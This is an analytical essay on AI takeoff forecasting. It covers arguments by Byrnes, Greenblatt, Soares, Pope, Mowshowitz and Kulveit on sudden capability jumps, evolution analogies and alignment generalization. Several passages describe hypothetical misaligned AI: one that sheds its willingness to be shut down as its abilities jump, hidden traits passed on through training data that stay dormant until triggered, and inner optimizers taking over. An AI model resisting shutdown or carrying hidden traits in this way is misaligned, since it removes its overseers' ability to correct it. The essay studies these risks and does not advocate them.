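### Reasoning models as a test case

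Reasoning models are the closest thing to a key insight since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the shift to these models gave about the same gain as ten times more pretraining compute, although reasoning models cost much more to run.

A tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth in training compute at 4.1-fold a year. But o1 was only about four months ahead of the earlier trend on METR's measure, probably in part because the first version was crude. The tenfold increase in reasoning compute that Epoch AI estimated came only with o3.

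OpenAI's lead on the same measure lasted about two months, until Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Release dates don't show whether Anthropic learned from OpenAI or was already working on similar ideas, but either way the insight did not give OpenAI a lasting lead.

The speed-up that followed o1 also appears on measures other than METR's. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested how well several possible curves predicted data they had not been fitted to, using four measures of capability. Three of the four gave strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models. A skeptic would have predicted the modest first gain and the quick arrival of a competitor, but the acceleration suggests that one good idea can speed up a whole field without giving anyone a runaway lead.

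### Byrnes's missing algorithm

Byrnes gives this evidence little weight because he thinks it concerns the wrong kind of AI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he accepts that language models improve through ever more compute and research, but he expects them never to reach AGI, meaning systems that can, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. He doesn't defend that expectation there. He does argue that a different learning algorithm, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", remains to be found, and that its arrival would be abrupt.

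Byrnes's evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. It consists of about a hundred million repeating units of broadly similar design, and in his view it is one learning algorithm that starts from a random state and can learn almost anything. For example, a person can learn to operate a new kind of robot without anyone redesigning their brain. Neuroscientists have dozens of theories of how the cortex works, but nobody has turned one into a program with comparable abilities. Byrnes concludes that AI still lacks at least one important idea about learning.

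He then estimates what would happen once someone finds it.

1. **Compute.** Training a human-level system from scratch might take one gaming GPU. He puts the requirement at a thousandth of what developers used for language models in 2022, which works out at about 2 × 10^22 operations if GPT-4 is the comparison.
2. **Research.** Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of work. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of takeoff through language models, has millions.
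3. **Time.** The same interval might last anywhere from almost nothing to two years. A single training run might even cross the whole range.

Byrnes's argument depends mostly on the second estimate. Language models become useful early because they imitate human text, and Byrnes thinks they then struggle to go far beyond what people already know. A learner that does not imitate has to work out everything for itself, so it stays unimpressive for much longer. By the time it can do intellectual work that language models can't, its designers have already solved nearly all the hard problems. He compares this kind of learner to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that learned only from games against itself. He writes that getting such a program to the level of a skilled person took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took very little more.

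After that, the developers could easily improve the system by adding more artificial neurons, running it faster, copying it, and merging what the copies had learned. Gradualists usually answer that developers will already have used such easy improvements to compensate for other weaknesses. Byrnes accepts the logic but says that some other bottleneck must then hold the system back. That bottleneck would have to allow impressive results yet still block superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of experiments, and he can't think of one.

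This takeoff does not depend on AI improving itself. In Byrnes's view, an AI good enough to do excellent AI research would already be good at everything else, so self-improvement would only shorten the last part of an already short period. He also expects the world to get little warning, because the method would look like today's probabilistic programming, a niche field with a few enthusiasts, until shortly before the end.

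Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely turn up suddenly when people could have invented them years earlier, though he lists exceptions such as wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025. He also draws on the history of language models. If the core algorithm improved so little after the Transformer, he suggests, researchers get close to the best their data and hardware allow soon after they start on a method, and would do so with the next one too. He calls this weak evidence, but it reverses the skeptics' reading, since the lack of further key insights within one method becomes a reason to expect the next method to mature fast.

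### Crude versions and large clusters

Ryan Greenblatt wrote the fullest reply in the comments under *Foom & Doom 1*. He argues that somebody will have a worse version of the algorithm before anyone has the complete one, and will probably combine it with language models, so the new method will continue the existing trend instead of replacing it overnight. He also expects the first version that works to need a great deal of compute. He thinks that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone will use a much larger cluster to train a system that automates big parts of AI research.

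Byrnes's own figures make this plausible. If the finished algorithm needs 2 × 10^22 operations, a version a thousand times less efficient needs 2 × 10^25, which is what OpenAI used for GPT-4. Large developers could therefore reach human-level ability long before the algorithm was efficient. Greenblatt roughly estimates that a human brain does 3 × 10^23 operations in a lifetime, which is between those two figures, and in 2025 he put the cost of that much computation at about $200,000.

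Greenblatt also denied that a simple core can be developed quickly. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took years of research to reach their present level. He estimated that in Go, getting an AlphaZero-like program from skilled human play to strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times more compute, if developers choose the best design for each amount of compute. That is a small range by the standards of AI, but developers would still have to pass through it.

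The two also disagreed about imitation. Greenblatt expects developers to feed a brain-like system huge amounts of human text to get useful results sooner, which would make its progress through the human range smoother. Byrnes thinks imitation would get in the way, because a person who reflexively repeats a puzzling claim learns less than one who asks what it means. He agrees that predicting what others will say, as opposed to imitating them, is helpful. Greenblatt thought this distinction mattered little for his purposes, because human data would help the system improve more continuously either way.

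Another commenter suggested that the brain might depend on about twenty separate innovations, each useful alone. Researchers could then find a few of them, build a weak or very expensive AGI, and need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that his claim covers only the stretch from AI that does impressive things language models can't do to superintelligence. He said crude versions would exist below that level but would get little attention. This answers the objection that bad versions always come first, but only if language models are capable enough that a half-finished rival goes unnoticed, yet not so capable that the rival can't suddenly surpass them.

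The brain may not prove that an undiscovered algorithm exists. One commenter quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who holds that machine learning has already "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter also noted that several alternatives to the Transformer match it without substantially beating it, which suggests a shared limit that new designs don't remove. Even if this is right, the brain's ability to learn from far less data than a language model would still need explaining.

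### Whether a missing insight is evidence that none remains

The claim that deep learning has had no key insight is too strong, since the Transformer was one by any reasonable standard. Nor does the record suggest that the supply has run out. Alexander estimated when the next paradigm might come from how long ago the last one did, using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. The chance of still waiting after *x* further years is then:

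t / (t + x)

The Transformer was nine years old when he wrote, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 1 − 9/12, or 25%. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after a little over five years. The rule is crude, but it makes it hard to take smooth progress as a sign that no large discoveries remain.

The record somewhat favours skeptics who doubt that such a discovery would produce a jump. The Transformer and the reasoning recipe are the two clearest cases, and neither took its discoverer from an unimpressive system to an unbeatable one. But two cases are very few. Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes no prior knowledge and adds one success and one failure to the count, puts the chance that the next insight produces such a leap at one in four. Grace's finding that large jumps are rare across technologies should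 push that figure lower.

The evidence so far counts more against Yudkowsky's 2008 version of the simple-core view than against Byrnes's. Yudkowsky expected that small computers would suffice and that discoveries would not spread beyond their discoverers, but today's general-purpose systems needed huge amounts of compute and share most of their methods. Byrnes makes no such prediction about language models, so their smooth progress is about as likely if he is right as if he is wrong. The models' success does bear on his claim that they are a dead end. If systems built on language models begin to run projects lasting many months without human help, the case for needing a different algorithm becomes much weaker.

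If a new algorithm does come, the chance of a jump depends heavily on who gets it working first. Byrnes imagines researchers who experiment with toy models and publish their results, with no need for a data center. Alexander thinks large developers will ignore new methods while scaling still works, then try the existing proposals within months of it stalling, so that progress resumes roughly where language models left off. A developer who trains a half-finished idea on a large cluster produces Greenblatt's expensive early version. If nobody with a cluster takes an interest until a small group has the complete algorithm, that early version never appears, and Byrnes's jump becomes much more likely.

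## The analogy with human evolution and the sharp left turn

Byrnes treats the human brain as proof that a better learning algorithm exists. Other proponents of a fast takeoff argue from how the brain evolved. Natural selection worked on animals for hundreds of millions of years, and then one species of ape went from stone tools to rockets in a tiny fraction of that time. If training a neural network resembles natural selection, years of smooth progress are weak evidence about what comes next. The skeptics' third premise is that the two processes differ in the feature that made humans advance so suddenly.

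### Soares's argument from apes

Soares reasons from the only case of intelligence emerging that anyone can study. His argument depends on inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how well an animal gets copies of its genes into later generations, both through its own young and by helping relatives. It goes as follows:

1. Natural selection shaped apes for genetic fitness. It did so through drives such as hunger and the enjoyment of sex, which led to surviving offspring in the world those apes lived in.
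2. Humans then became able to reason about almost anything, and this ability spread quickly to tasks that selection had never rewarded. Nobody had to breed generations of rocket engineers before people reached the Moon.
3. The link to the original objective did not spread with the ability. People can now work out what would maximize their genetic fitness, but they don't eat or have sex for that reason, and they invented condoms.
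4. Developers also shape an AI by rewarding what it does in training. At some point one team's AI will generalize far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, and the good behaviour it learned in training will not carry over.

Gradualists expect slightly weaker AI systems to come first and keep a stronger one in check. Soares replies that humans pulled far ahead of other animals. With machines, they fly faster and higher and carry heavier loads than any other species, so the curves of the animal kingdom's capabilities over time bend sharply when humans arrive. He knew the usual responses, including that natural selection is an unintelligent process and that culture made the difference, but chose not to argue the point in that essay. Pope's reply a year later gives the fullest version of the argument about culture.

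### Pope's account of the human leap

An optimizer is a process that repeatedly changes something to improve its score on some measure. Pope describes human history as one optimizer inside another. Evolution, the outer one, makes one small change to a species' genes per generation. Learning, the inner one, changes each animal's brain many times a second throughout its life.

In most species, everything the inner process achieves is lost when the animal dies, because only its genes reach the next generation, and they don't contain what it learned. But humans talk, teach and copy one another, so part of what one generation learns becomes better training material for the next.

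Pope estimates how much difference this made:

- A brain that makes two updates a second for 20 years, the length of a generation, makes 2 × 20 × 31.6 million, or about 1.2 billion, updates. Evolution makes one in the same time.
- If one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns enters the lasting stock of culture, that is worth about 120,000 updates.
- Culture therefore advances roughly 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

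He considers these figures conservative, partly because a single change to a brain probably captures more information than a single step of evolution. They are still very rough. Nobody has measured the share passed on, assumed here to be one part in 10,000, and adjusting some synapses is so different from shifting a population's genes that comparing their counts is more an illustration than a measurement. But the argument depends only on the ratio being large. If the share were one part in a million, culture would still be about 1,200 times faster, and the two would be equally fast only at about one part in 1.2 billion.

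On this account, the brains of human ancestors improved smoothly as they grew and became more efficient. For a long time this made little difference to what the species could do, because each generation had to learn from scratch. Once knowledge could build up across generations, the previously wasted learning ability took effect all at once. Pope thinks this explains the whole leap in human abilities, so there is no need to suppose that intelligence in general tends to arrive in bursts.

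### Why AI training has no comparable reserve

A laboratory that imitated evolution would divide its compute among millions of tiny models, train each from scratch, delete them all, and make one slight change to the design before starting again. Pope points out that developers instead put their compute into one large model and use much smaller ones to tune the training beforehand, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. He doubts that all the tuning for GPT-4 used as much compute as the final training run, but he gives no figures.

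Developers still discard some past computation, because each new model usually starts from random weights instead of building on the last one. The loss is small, however, because each model uses so much more compute than its predecessor. If every generation uses ten times as much as the one before, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest one (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on), so recycling every past calculation would gain a developer only 11%. If each generation uses four times as much, the gain is a third, which is still far below a factor of 100,000.

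Researchers have also deliberately put one learning process inside another. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, used 10 to 40 times more compute on the inner process than on the outer one. According to Pope, later researchers got about the same performance after removing nearly all of the inner computation. He argues that a developer could repeat the human leap by the same mechanism only by building an inner learner with an objective that leaves out human values, giving it about a billion times the optimization power of the outer process, and leaving it unsupervised. No sane developer would do this, even one who cared only about capability.

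Pope's analogy is a car company, run by insane space clowns, that uses landmines as hubcaps. Its cars explode, but other manufacturers learn nothing about their own cars from this. He thinks that if we understand why humans leapt ahead, and the reason does not apply to AI, AI forecasters should stop citing evolution altogether, even as an illustration.

Byrnes took up the challenge in the comments under the essay, using the whole industry instead of a single laboratory. Many companies run training processes whose objectives don't include human values, and some of them take little interest in safety. The outer process is the market, which copies and funds whoever does best on benchmarks, and it is billions of times weaker than the training runs inside it. Pope answered that no single developer will suddenly get between 100,000 and a billion times more compute than everyone before it. Byrnes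 thought this missed his point, because a better algorithm could give a training run important new abilities without any such increase. Pope agreed that sudden jumps from causes like that were more likely, and said he had argued in the essay only that human evolution is no evidence for them.

### Two routes to a fast takeoff that remain

Pope thinks a takeoff could still be fast in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research and so produce better AI systems, with progress speeding up sharply around the time their contributions exceed those of people. Or an AI could seek out training data that gives it new skills. For example, an AI trying to improve at bioengineering might gather and analyze biological data in a cycle much faster than that of human science.

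He expects either route to be less abrupt than the human leap, because neither would suddenly release a learner many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it. He also expects people to have more chance to prepare, since they can already experiment with AI that helps with research and with models that explore for themselves. Finally, he expects narrower gains. He argues that humans became good at so many things because they widened the material they learned from over many generations, through science, and not because of a small change to the brain. An AI would likewise need data from a new field to become good at it, and it could refine its existing data only so far without running new experiments.

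The first route has become less hypothetical since 2023, now that METR tentatively attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to the use of AI in research. So far the speed-up looks like a steeper slope. AI does not yet contribute more than people, so Pope's account of a sharp bend remains untested.

### Can understanding a precedent make it irrelevant?

Zvi Mowshowitz responded at length in 2023, after Pope's essay won its prize. He objected mainly to its standard of evidence. Forecasters constantly reason from a reference class, a group of past cases that resemble the one they are forecasting. They usually know something about why each past case turned out as it did, and they can always find a difference from the present one. He argued that if this were enough to discard a case, hardly any reference class would be usable.

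He also asked readers to imagine a different history, in which civilization developed steadily over millions of years and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible. Anyone who learned that this was our history would surely worry less about a sharp left turn in AI. But if that history would have been evidence against a sharp left turn, our actual history must be evidence for one. Even the space clowns seemed informative to him, because if such a company had come to dominate the car market, people should trust car companies less.

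Pope answered by comparing how likely a leap like the human one was if optimizing processes have a general tendency to produce leaps, and if they don't. He reads Soares as thinking it was nearly certain in the first case and nearly impossible in the second. Pope himself thinks it was nearly certain in both, because evolution wasted so much learning that any species able to keep some of it would quickly pull ahead.

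The likelihood ratio from the first section shows how much rests on this one judgment. Take someone who begins with a 25% credence in a general tendency to leap, and assume that such a tendency would have made the human leap certain. The credence after learning about humans depends on how probable the leap was without the tendency:

| Chance of the human leap without a general tendency | Likelihood ratio | Credence afterwards |
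|---|---|---|
| 5% (close to Soares's view, as Pope reads it) | 20 | 87% |
| One in three (Christiano's illustration) | 3 | 50% |
| 95% (close to Pope's view) | 1.05 | 26% |

The percentages are invented, apart from Christiano's. Mowshowitz is right about the logic, since even in the last row the credence rises a little, so "no evidence" is strictly an overstatement. The percentages also show why Pope was not much troubled. He considers the gradual history Mowshowitz imagined close to impossible, and said that observing it would break nearly all his ideas about how optimizing processes gain abilities.

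On reference classes, Pope replied that most pairs of facts, such as the dust on his pillow and North Korea's nuclear program, have no bearing on each other. Two cases can share causes and still be uninformative about each other if those causes have different effects in each. For example, more steps by a stronger optimizer produce more progress in both evolution and AI. In AI, this implies that scaling will keep working as it has. In human history, it implied a leap, because the arrival of culture let around a billion times more optimizing power contribute to progress.

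Mowshowitz agreed that if the human leap was bound to happen, the leap itself is not worth citing, and the discussion should move to the mechanisms that made it inevitable. But he thought most people find those mechanisms obvious only after seeing how things turned out, which is a reason to keep talking about evolution. Hindsight is the weak point in Pope's 95%, because Pope worked out his explanation knowing the result, and nobody can check what he would have predicted for a clever ape two million years ago.

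The two also differed over whether the remaining routes to a fast takeoff are really unlike the human one. To Mowshowitz, an AI that improves AI research resembles people working out how to train other people, and an AI that seeks out data resembles people who create teaching material for their children. He set a takeoff lasting a few years beside the lengths of earlier eras:

- millions of years for human-like primates
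- hundreds of thousands for *Homo sapiens*
- tens of thousands for the transmission of culture
- millennia for farming
- centuries for industry
- decades for computing

A takeoff of a few years would continue the series of shrinking intervals, and he considered that sharp enough. The pattern is suggestive, but people tend to list more milestones the closer they get to the present, which makes the intervals shrink in almost any history. Pope thought AI research had only a low similarity to culture, and data-seeking a moderate one. He also pointed out that a fast takeoff is a sharp left turn only if alignment fails too.

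### How well anyone understands the rise of culture

Pope's conclusion depends on knowing what made humans leap ahead. Jan Kulveit, who also replied in 2023, called Pope's version of the biology somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass on more than their genes. Parents teach their young, the young imitate their parents, mothers send chemical signals to offspring in the womb, and beavers leave dams behind. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that the ability has evolved repeatedly, so Kulveit found it odd that a huge advantage of this kind would have gone unused until humans.

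Kulveit's best example is the mirror neuron, a brain cell that is active both when a monkey does something and when it watches another monkey do the same thing. About 10% of the neurons in two regions of the monkey brain are mirror neurons. He considers this a wide channel for copying behaviour, one that existed long before humans.

Perhaps, then, the important event was the start of a second kind of evolution. Once people who held an idea passed it on, on average, to more than one other person, ideas could spread and compete much as genes do, only faster. This search through ideas led to fire, symbolic language and the division of labour, each of which brought large advantages. In Kulveit's illustration of how this differs from Pope's story, repeating one particular string of 128 bits gives our ancestors a magic spell that raises their fitness by 50%. They could have more than enough capacity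 to pass the string on but not have found it yet. Such a world is much more prone to sudden jumps than one in which the capacity to pass information between generations slowly grows.

He did not claim that this is what happened. Some ten thousand generations of genetic evolution have since adapted people to culture, which hides what started the leap. People absorb far more from their elders than chimpanzees do, but that may be a result of the leap rather than its cause. He compared this to chihuahuas, which differ greatly from wolves in temperament, though nobody thinks that hidden reserves of harmlessness explain how they arose. Kulveit concluded that the human case supports no strong inference about AI in either direction, and he was also skeptical of confident arguments for a discontinuity.

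One commenter defended Pope, arguing that most of these animal channels are far weaker than speech. A beaver that leaves a dam has not taught others how to build one, and imitation copies an action without the reason for it. The commenter suggested amending Pope's claim to say that other animals can pass on knowledge but don't improve it step by step over generations.

The archaeological record supports the amended version. A commenter with a background in neuroscience gave these dates in reply to Mowshowitz. Human ancestors made stone tools about 2.5 million years ago and fires about 1.5 million years ago. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago, with only a moderate advantage over its rivals, and farming began independently in six places about 12,000 years ago. So toolmakers must have passed on skills for more than two million years before anything like a takeoff. On Pope's arithmetic,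 passing on even a millionth of what they learned would have made their culture over a thousand times faster than genetic evolution, yet their tools improved very slowly. Either they passed on a tiny share of what they learned, or passing on skills was not enough to produce rapid progress.

The same dates are also a problem for Soares's version, because the curves did not bend when the new species appeared. The commenter guesses that evolution spent some 250,000 years reorganizing an already large brain before it became very capable. If so, changes to the brain contributed more to human capability than Pope allows, and better architecture might bring similar gains in AI.

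### Selecting and accumulating ideas

Byrnes has an explanation of why transmission was not enough. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* he names three ingredients that evolution, science and individual learning all need:

1. **Generation:** producing and passing on new variations or ideas.
2. **Selection:** keeping those that work.
3. **Open-ended accumulation:** building further variations on the ones already kept.

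Byrnes thinks Pope's argument covers only the first ability, transmitting ideas. Humans transmit ideas at a high rate and other animals at a very low one. Language models are closer to humans, so Pope expects no sudden change from this ability. Byrnes thinks the sudden change would come when AI can transmit, generate and judge ideas. A system that can generate ideas but not judge them still needs a person to reject the bad ones. A system that can do all three, or a group of such systems, could keep improving far beyond what people know.

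His example is a group of mathematicians who spend a month locked in a building with pens and paper. They get no new data, yet they come out with more and better mathematics than they took in. AlphaZero could also improve without outside material, because the rules of chess determined who had won. AI can now do something similar in formal mathematics, where a program called a proof assistant checks each step. But mathematicians worked for centuries without one, relying on what Byrnes calls discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. People use the same sense in law, military strategy and business, where no such check exists.

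Pope had already answered this in his reply to Mowshowitz, where he described how a model might teach itself. The model produces many attempts, some process scores them, and the developer trains the model on the best ones and repeats the cycle. This works as long as the scores track real quality. They do so unusually well in chess and mathematical proof, where checking is easy. In most other subjects, the scores eventually diverge from real quality and improvement stops. Pope wrote that the world would look very different if anyone had an easy, reliable way to tell which of two scientific theories or engineering designs was better.

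Byrnes thinks this undervalues human judgment, which can improve without an outside referee. People who think about mathematics for years get better at telling which ideas are worth pursuing. He also rejects the assumption behind Pope's data-seeking route that a lack of new data limits an AI's knowledge. Some scientists make far more progress per measurement than others, and many useful findings are in published papers that nobody has analyzed properly. He considers it nonsense to use the number of experiments an AI has run to estimate how far it has gone beyond human knowledge.

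Byrnes raises the cynical objection that moral philosophy and economics, where people must rely on discernment, make little progress. He accepts that this is partly true but calls the full claim much too strong. The disagreement is about how far judgment can go without tests. The history of science doesn't settle it, since most successful fields used both judgment and tests.

The other gap is in accumulating knowledge. In early 2025 Byrnes wrote that public models did not yet combine the three ingredients to any significant degree. A person who realizes that a belief is wrong can drop it for good, and a healthy science removes mistakes from its textbooks, but a language model could build on its own conclusions only within one stretch of text. Kulveit had made a similar point about GPT-4, which could learn something new in one conversation and not know it in the next. Another critic of Pope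 argued that a mathematician can state a new theorem to colleagues who then use it freely, whereas a language model first needs many examples in training. Defenders of the models answered that a model easily uses a new fact if it is in the text it is given, and that people also need several repetitions before they remember a fact.

These criticisms use Pope's explanation of the human leap against his conclusion. If humans leapt ahead when learners began to keep what they used to lose, a model that forgets each conversation may have room for a similar leap. The size of that leap is hard to judge. If a company uses about as much compute to run its models as to train them, making the models learn permanently from all of that use would roughly double the compute that contributes to lasting learning, which is far less than a 100,000-fold increase. But compute is a poor measure of how much anyone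 learns, and so is Pope's count of brain updates.

Selection, at least, seems to be improving gradually. In late 2026, the tests of AI that METR asked models to design were still not useful, as Byrnes would expect, but they were much closer to being useful than a year earlier.

Byrnes says a new training run with a better method might keep improving, but he thinks a more gradual transition is more likely, perhaps over a couple of years, and he fears people will waste that time. He also distinguishes this change from both scaling and AI research. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with much the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, and nobody from outside redesigned them. The corresponding AI system would improve by thinking and working, without anyone training a better successor.

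Byrnes agrees with Pope about evolution itself. He compares the human genome to the code a programmer writes to train an AI, and a human lifetime to the training run. In this comparison, evolution corresponds at most to researchers automatically tuning a few settings.

### Whether alignment spreads as far as ability

The other half of the sharp left turn is the claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Soares argues that an AI learns the same lessons about thinking accurately from very different tasks, because those lessons work everywhere, but that nothing similar pulls its goals toward the ones its developers intended. He imagines a company that trains its AI in video games to let certain characters remove it from play, and also trains it not to convince itself that bad outcomes are unlikely. When the AI's abilities increase sharply, it keeps the lesson about wishful thinking,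 because that helps with any goal, but loses its willingness to be shut down, because being shut down interferes with almost any goal.

Kaj Sotala disputes the example behind this argument. He argues that fitness is biologists' measure of how strongly selection favours a trait, and that selection acts on the traits themselves. Dark peppered moths did better in sooty English cities and pale ones did better once the air cleared, so selection favoured opposite colours at different times. In humans, evolution favoured sexual desire, care for children and a willingness to limit family size in hard times, but it never trained people to want genetic fitness. People limited their families through neglect and infanticide long before modern contraception. On this account, people still pursue what selection gave them, and an AI trained toward one constant target might keep to it more closely than humans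 did to a shifting one.

Jacob Cannell's *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023) describes the worry that a powerful optimizer will produce an inner optimizer with its own goals, which then takes over. Byrnes summarizes Cannell and Katja Grace as arguing that the emergence of humans has not gone badly for evolution, since humans have not died out, most still want children, and they or their descendants may one day settle other planets.

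Byrnes replies with a story about Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago, gives them sensible drives, tests them in Africa and leaves. She returns to find ice cream, video games, hunger-suppressing drugs and birth rates below replacement in most countries. It is pointless to ask whether she would be pleased, since she is fictional and could have had any of several goals, but she would certainly be surprised, even though she designed the drives in full detail. Programmers might be just as surprised by an AI that has had time to invent new options for itself.

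Beren Millidge argues, against Soares, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, because it is usually easier to know what one wants than how to get it. A person who has no idea how to make a devastating plague can still firmly oppose making one, and an AI that learns human preferences could likewise apply them to things it cannot yet do. Byrnes thinks this works well while people check the AI's work at every stage, as they mostly do now. He doubts it would work for an AI that goes through generation, selection and accumulation unsupervised, because each round changes the concepts it used to learn those preferences.

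Pope proposed a way to test part of the dispute. He listed eight alignment methods, such as training on human feedback, and eleven recent capability advances, such as Chinchilla's better use of data. He expected that none of the advances would interfere badly with any of the methods, except where a method depends on the details of a network's insides. Researchers could test any of the 88 pairs by applying the advance and checking whether the alignment method still works. One commenter objected that the worry had always been about large advances, which might break methods that small ones leave intact.

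Newer evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a model trained on documents meant to make it more aligned. The training affected behaviour on tests close to the documents, but the effect faded on more distant ones. In realistic conversations and tasks, the model scored about the same as one trained on documents that depicted misaligned behaviour. This fits Soares's picture of shallow alignment, but the harmful documents lost their influence too, so the result is better evidence that this method is weak than that good intentions collapse. OpenAI researchers have also reported that rewarding beneficial behaviour in realistic settings through reinforcement learning can make models more robustly aligned. Neither study followed a model through a sudden gain in ability.

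Pope already considered data-seeking the riskier of his two routes, because a model gets its values mostly from its data. Another line of research bears on this risk. Developers routinely train cheaper models on the outputs of stronger ones. Zershaaneh Qureshi, introducing an interview with the AI researcher Owain Evans, writes that removing a misaligned model's visibly bad outputs may not be enough to keep its unwanted traits out of the new model. The traits could survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one model trained on the outputs and not another. An AI that repeatedly refines its own training data would give such traits many chances to pass from one version to the next.

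The optimists' most common evidence is that stronger models have generally been easier to direct, and that old techniques often work better on them. But Soares wrote in 2022 that he expected AI systems to do better and better on measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, creating a false sense of security. He had also said in advance that he would not count a model's good answers to moral questions against his view. The optimists' evidence is therefore about equally likely whether he or they are right. Soares named two things that might change his mind: a technical understanding of how intelligence works, and AI passing certain thresholds of ability without a sharp left turn. He could not specify the thresholds beforehand, but hoped to recognize them when he saw them.

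## Whether progress so far says anything about later stages

Soares's refusal to count the good behaviour of today's models as evidence is part of a broader argument. Fast-takeoff proponents hold that deep learning's record so far comes from a stage their prediction does not cover. They expected smooth progress below some critical level, so ten more years of it would not change their minds. They give different reasons for this view, and some are much better than others.

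### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky's main illustration is the first nuclear reactor, which the physicist Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in December 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. As AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* explains, the comparison is to how a single pile goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as its builders add material, not to the jump in explosive power that nuclear weapons brought.

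When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further splittings that each splitting causes. If *k* is 0.5, one splitting leads on average to half a splitting, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 2 including the first. For any *k* below 1, the total is 1 / (1 − *k*), so it is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. Once *k* reaches 1, the chain no longer dies out.

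In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, written during his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky compared a *k* of 0.9994 with the 1.0006 of Fermi's first self-sustaining reaction. Suppose a pile with each *k* starts with 1,000 splittings. After 10,000 rounds, the first has about 2 splittings per round and the second about 400,000, though their *k* values differ by about 0.12%. Fermi let his reaction run for 28 minutes, and its radioactivity doubled every two minutes, so it grew about 16,000-fold.

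For AI, *k* would be the number of further improvements that each improvement sets off. While *k* is below 1, progress depends on people and looks gradual. Once it passes 1, each round of improvements sets off a larger one. Someone who believes in such a threshold would expect progress so far to have been smooth.

Yudkowsky called the analogy to a nuclear pile inexact from the start. A pile repeats the same reaction, but the same software improvement can't be applied twice to the same line of code, and there is no common unit for counting different improvements.

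A pile below the threshold also gives some warning. Each time Fermi had the control rod pulled out a little further, the radioactivity rose and then levelled off at a new height. By the formula above, those heights grow without limit as *k* approaches 1, so anyone who plots 1 divided by the reading will see the line fall toward zero and can estimate where it will get there. If AI's *k* rises gradually, progress should speed up noticeably before it becomes self-sustaining. A proponent of sudden jumps who supposes that *k* will leap from well below 1 to well above it needs a separate argument for that leap, which is itself a sharp jump.

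Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth either. With a factor of 1.0006, a quantity takes about 1,155 rounds to double. Fermi's pile doubled in two minutes, or about a tenth of a second per round. If each round of AI improvement took three months, doubling at the same factor would take nearly 290 years. A takeoff in days requires a factor far above 1, extremely short rounds, or both.

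In their 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about what would happen around the point where AI's own contribution to progress overtakes the human one. Christiano thought that if some system could take off in a day, a system years earlier could have taken off in a month, and would have done so first. He expected AI to overtake humans when their contributions were about equally fast, with AI's usefulness then doubling in about a year. He thought that expecting this to happen only once AI's usefulness doubled every ten seconds was like predicting that cultural evolution would be infinitely fast, when the obvious guess was that it would overtake genetic evolution on reaching the same speed.

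Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. He thought people had taken 10,000 years, a very short time for evolution, to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI.

Christiano's argument assumes that developers use each generation of AI to build the next as soon as it helps. He accepted that a hard takeoff was very likely if people refused, or were unable, to use AI for AI research and then one day became willing. Holding back a capable system through policy or distrust would be like adding layers to a nuclear pile with the control rods in.

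Fermi could work near the threshold because he had calculated beforehand that the pile would reach it between layers 56 and 57. He also knew that the pile would have exploded if *k* had gone about 0.65% higher. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, emphasizes this knowledge and argues that nobody can model AI even a fraction as well. It also argues that scientists who can't agree on where a lethal threshold lies should be more worried because they disagree.

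That is a good reason for caution, but also a weakness in the argument. A reader of the 2008 essay pointed out that Fermi could use a precise model to predict that something would happen at layer 57, while Yudkowsky had only a general warning that predictions from past experience can fail. Another reader defended Yudkowsky, arguing that Hanson's model was also a rough line drawn through a few historical events, and that Yudkowsky needed only to show that a change of regime was plausible. The pile example does show that, but not that AI has a threshold nearby. To argue for a nearby threshold, proponents have to turn to the human case or to something like Byrnes's missing algorithm.

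### Smooth only in hindsight

Yudkowsky also distrusts the claim that past progress was smooth. In 2021 he guaranteed that, whatever form a fast takeoff took, people would be able to look back and find earlier systems that had foreshadowed it. DeepMind's protein structure prediction program AlphaFold came before AlphaFold 2, but only AlphaFold 2 was good enough to start replacing other methods. AlphaGo used very little new technology, yet it broke the trend in how well computers played Go.

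Whether the pile's progress looks smooth depends on what is plotted. The number of layers rises steadily from 55 to 56 to 57, and *k* passes smoothly through 1. Radioactivity levels off after each step until the last, when it keeps rising. All three curves are accurate, so a historian can choose whichever one supports the story. When Christiano asked whether they could at least agree to measure the rate of AI progress, Yudkowsky replied, "What would even be the Y-axis on that graph?"

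Christiano proposed measuring either the compute needed to do a fixed task, which falls as methods improve, or the quality of the results that a fixed budget buys. For Go, he would have plotted Elo ratings against time or research spending. He guessed that the curve would look reasonable after adjusting for the change from single programmers to a large team at DeepMind, and he estimated the remaining jump at a few years of progress. He admitted that he knew too much about the outcome to deserve much credit for this guess.

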